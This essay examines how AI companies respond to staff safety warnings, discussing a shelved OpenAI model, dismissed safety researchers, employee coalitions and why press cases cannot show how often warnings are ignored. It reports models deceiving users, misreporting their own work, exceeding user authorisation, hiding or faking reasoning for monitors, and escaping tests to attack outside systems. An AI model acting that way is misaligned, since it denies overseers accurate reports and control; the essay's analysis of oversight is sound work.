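*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the tests found Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Astra was better at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described the choice as a trade-off.

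Here staff reported a concern, and leadership believed it and acted on it. That was easier than in the case of the emails, partly because the finding was a measured comparison with an earlier model, so nobody had to trust a tester's hunch. Staff and leadership also wanted nearly the same thing, because customers don't want a model that misreports its own work. The bias, as the running example uses the term, was therefore probably small.

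Outside pressure must have mattered too. Alabama's attorney general was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and three days earlier the company had reported another agent getting around its internet controls. A release that went wrong in October 2026 would have seriously damaged the company. The same test results might not have stopped a release a year earlier.

The evidence for this case is unusually good in one respect, since a named official explained the decision on the record. However, OpenAI didn't say which two evaluations Astra had failed, and it benefited from looking careful while under investigation. We also don't know whether Jain's team had to fight for the decision or executives readily agreed.

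### Three researchers dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They say they had raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that could speed up progress but make AI systems harder to understand or control. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times, gives both sides.

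The concern was partly that safety staff would be able to find out less in future. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of trouble. If a new design ends this, even an honest evaluator will have much less to report.

OpenAI suspected three employees of leaking its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with the researcher. A week later the company dismissed all three. Korbak, one of the three, said he was told that he had breached trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

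In an October 9 response, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company does not fire anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They declined to give details. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that a spokesperson had earlier referred to a pattern of misconduct.

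Both accounts could be largely true. People who care most about a danger are more likely to break a rule over it, and a company that finds them tiresome is more likely to enforce the rule strictly. OpenAI could have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but its silence means outsiders can't judge.

Most colleagues also have to guess at the reason for the dismissals, and their guesses affect what they report. In the earlier example, an employee spoke up only if she thought the chance of retaliation was below 20%. If she had put it at 10% before the dismissals, doubling her estimate would be enough to keep her silent. OpenAI's assurance can do little to prevent this, because a company that did punish critics would give the same assurance.

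OpenAI says it agrees that keeping models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. Its decision about the new designs isn't public. Model architecture is also one of the hardest subjects to check with outsiders. In its agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access", Anthropic tells employees not to share details of model architectures, because these are at high risk of leaking. An evaluator worried about a new architecture may therefore have nobody outside the company who can confirm her warning to leadership.

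### The dispute over unreleased models

By November 2026, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. This account comes from *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

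The sources gave different accounts of how leadership was failing. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which would be a failure to believe what staff told them. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which would be a failure to act. Better evidence might help with the first problem, but it won't change the mind of an executive who sees the danger and prefers to release anyway.

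Public statements suggest that disbelief is at most part of the explanation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace. Executives can believe the danger is real and still refuse to slow down alone.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. The delay was a concrete precaution, though it isn't clear whether staff reports prompted it.

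It is too early to call this a failure, because the companies hadn't yet made the decisions that staff feared. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but it is a small share of two companies with thousands of employees, and some of the sources worked elsewhere.

Staff may be getting less reliable information about the models they work on. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. An evaluator misled by a model could honestly report that its risk is low. Leadership might reasonably put less trust in reassuring reports about such models, even from staff it considers honest.

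### When staff act together

Employees began to organise across companies after the Hugging Face break-in. The Irish Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed the industry was building AI too quickly. By the time Jacob Coxon resigned in September, some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it by asking people still at AI companies to think about how to use their leverage by staying. The group's founders probably doubt that a well-argued memo to a manager is enough.

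Many of the employees who signed letters wanted an industry-wide pause, which they couldn't have got by reporting concerns to their own executives. No single executive can slow down the whole industry, and theirs worried about losing ground to Chinese companies and about breaking competition law if they agreed a pause with their rivals. An employee could therefore trust her company's reporting channel completely and still sign a letter.

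A group that signs a joint letter can also tell leadership something that individual reports can't. Suppose leadership suspects that 20 of 100 staff would sign any warning, whatever the evidence. It would learn little from a letter with 20 names, but if 60 people signed, at least 40 of them would not be habitual alarmists. Signing together also protects people from standing out. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had long kept quiet in public for fear of seeming too extreme.

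Extra signatures on a letter are weaker evidence that a concern is right if everybody has read the same group chat. Forty people who rely on the same frightening test result can all be wrong. A letter also has to be vague enough for everyone to sign, so leadership can learn from it how many people are worried but little about which model or safeguard worries them.

Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned. It is unclear whether the staff who had pressed for a pause influenced him. The Hugging Face break-in had given executives the same reasons to worry, and he may have been working on the 3,800-word essay for some time.

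### Why cases can't give a rate

These cases can't show whether AI companies usually ignore warnings, because an ignored warning is much more likely to reach the press than one that leadership heeded. If an executive adds a safeguard after reading an email, there is little reason to leak the email.

Suppose staff at one company give 200 warnings a year and leadership acts on 160, while staff at another give 50 and leadership acts on 10. Each company ignores 40 warnings. If 15% of ignored warnings reach the press, there will be about six stories about each company's executives refusing to listen. Readers couldn't tell from those stories that the first company acts on 80% of warnings and the second on 20%.

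Mistaken alarms are even harder to see, because nothing dramatic happens whether leadership heeds or ignores them. In the earlier example of a fairly accurate tester, 19 of 23 alarms were false, and reporters would hear about hardly any of those 19.

Accidents also make some warnings look wiser than they were. Suppose staff at a company have raised 30 different concerns, and each has an independent 5% chance of matching whatever goes wrong next. The chance that at least one of them matches is 79%. After the accident, reporters will find the employee who predicted it, and executives will look foolish for ignoring her. They may still have been right to set aside many of the other 29. This doesn't excuse OpenAI's executives, since monitoring is a much more basic need than most of what employees worry about, but it is a reason to ask what other concerns they had received.

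Companies also choose what to reveal. OpenAI had good reason to publicise that it had shelved Astra, but it would have had no reason to publicise releasing a model over its testers' objections.

Reporters have also looked harder at OpenAI than at its rivals, because its models have been involved in the largest known number of incidents. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Any concerns their staff raised beforehand would be just as relevant, and the number of stories about OpenAI is a poor guide to whether its rivals listen to their staff any better.

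METR has argued that independent investigators of such incidents should be able to interview staff, The Decoder reports. Interviews could show whether the leaders responsible for incident response missed the message board because nobody told them or because they didn't take it seriously. But investigators who start from an accident will mostly hear about the warnings that came true. To find out how often leaders are right to set a warning aside, they would also need to see the warnings that led to nothing.
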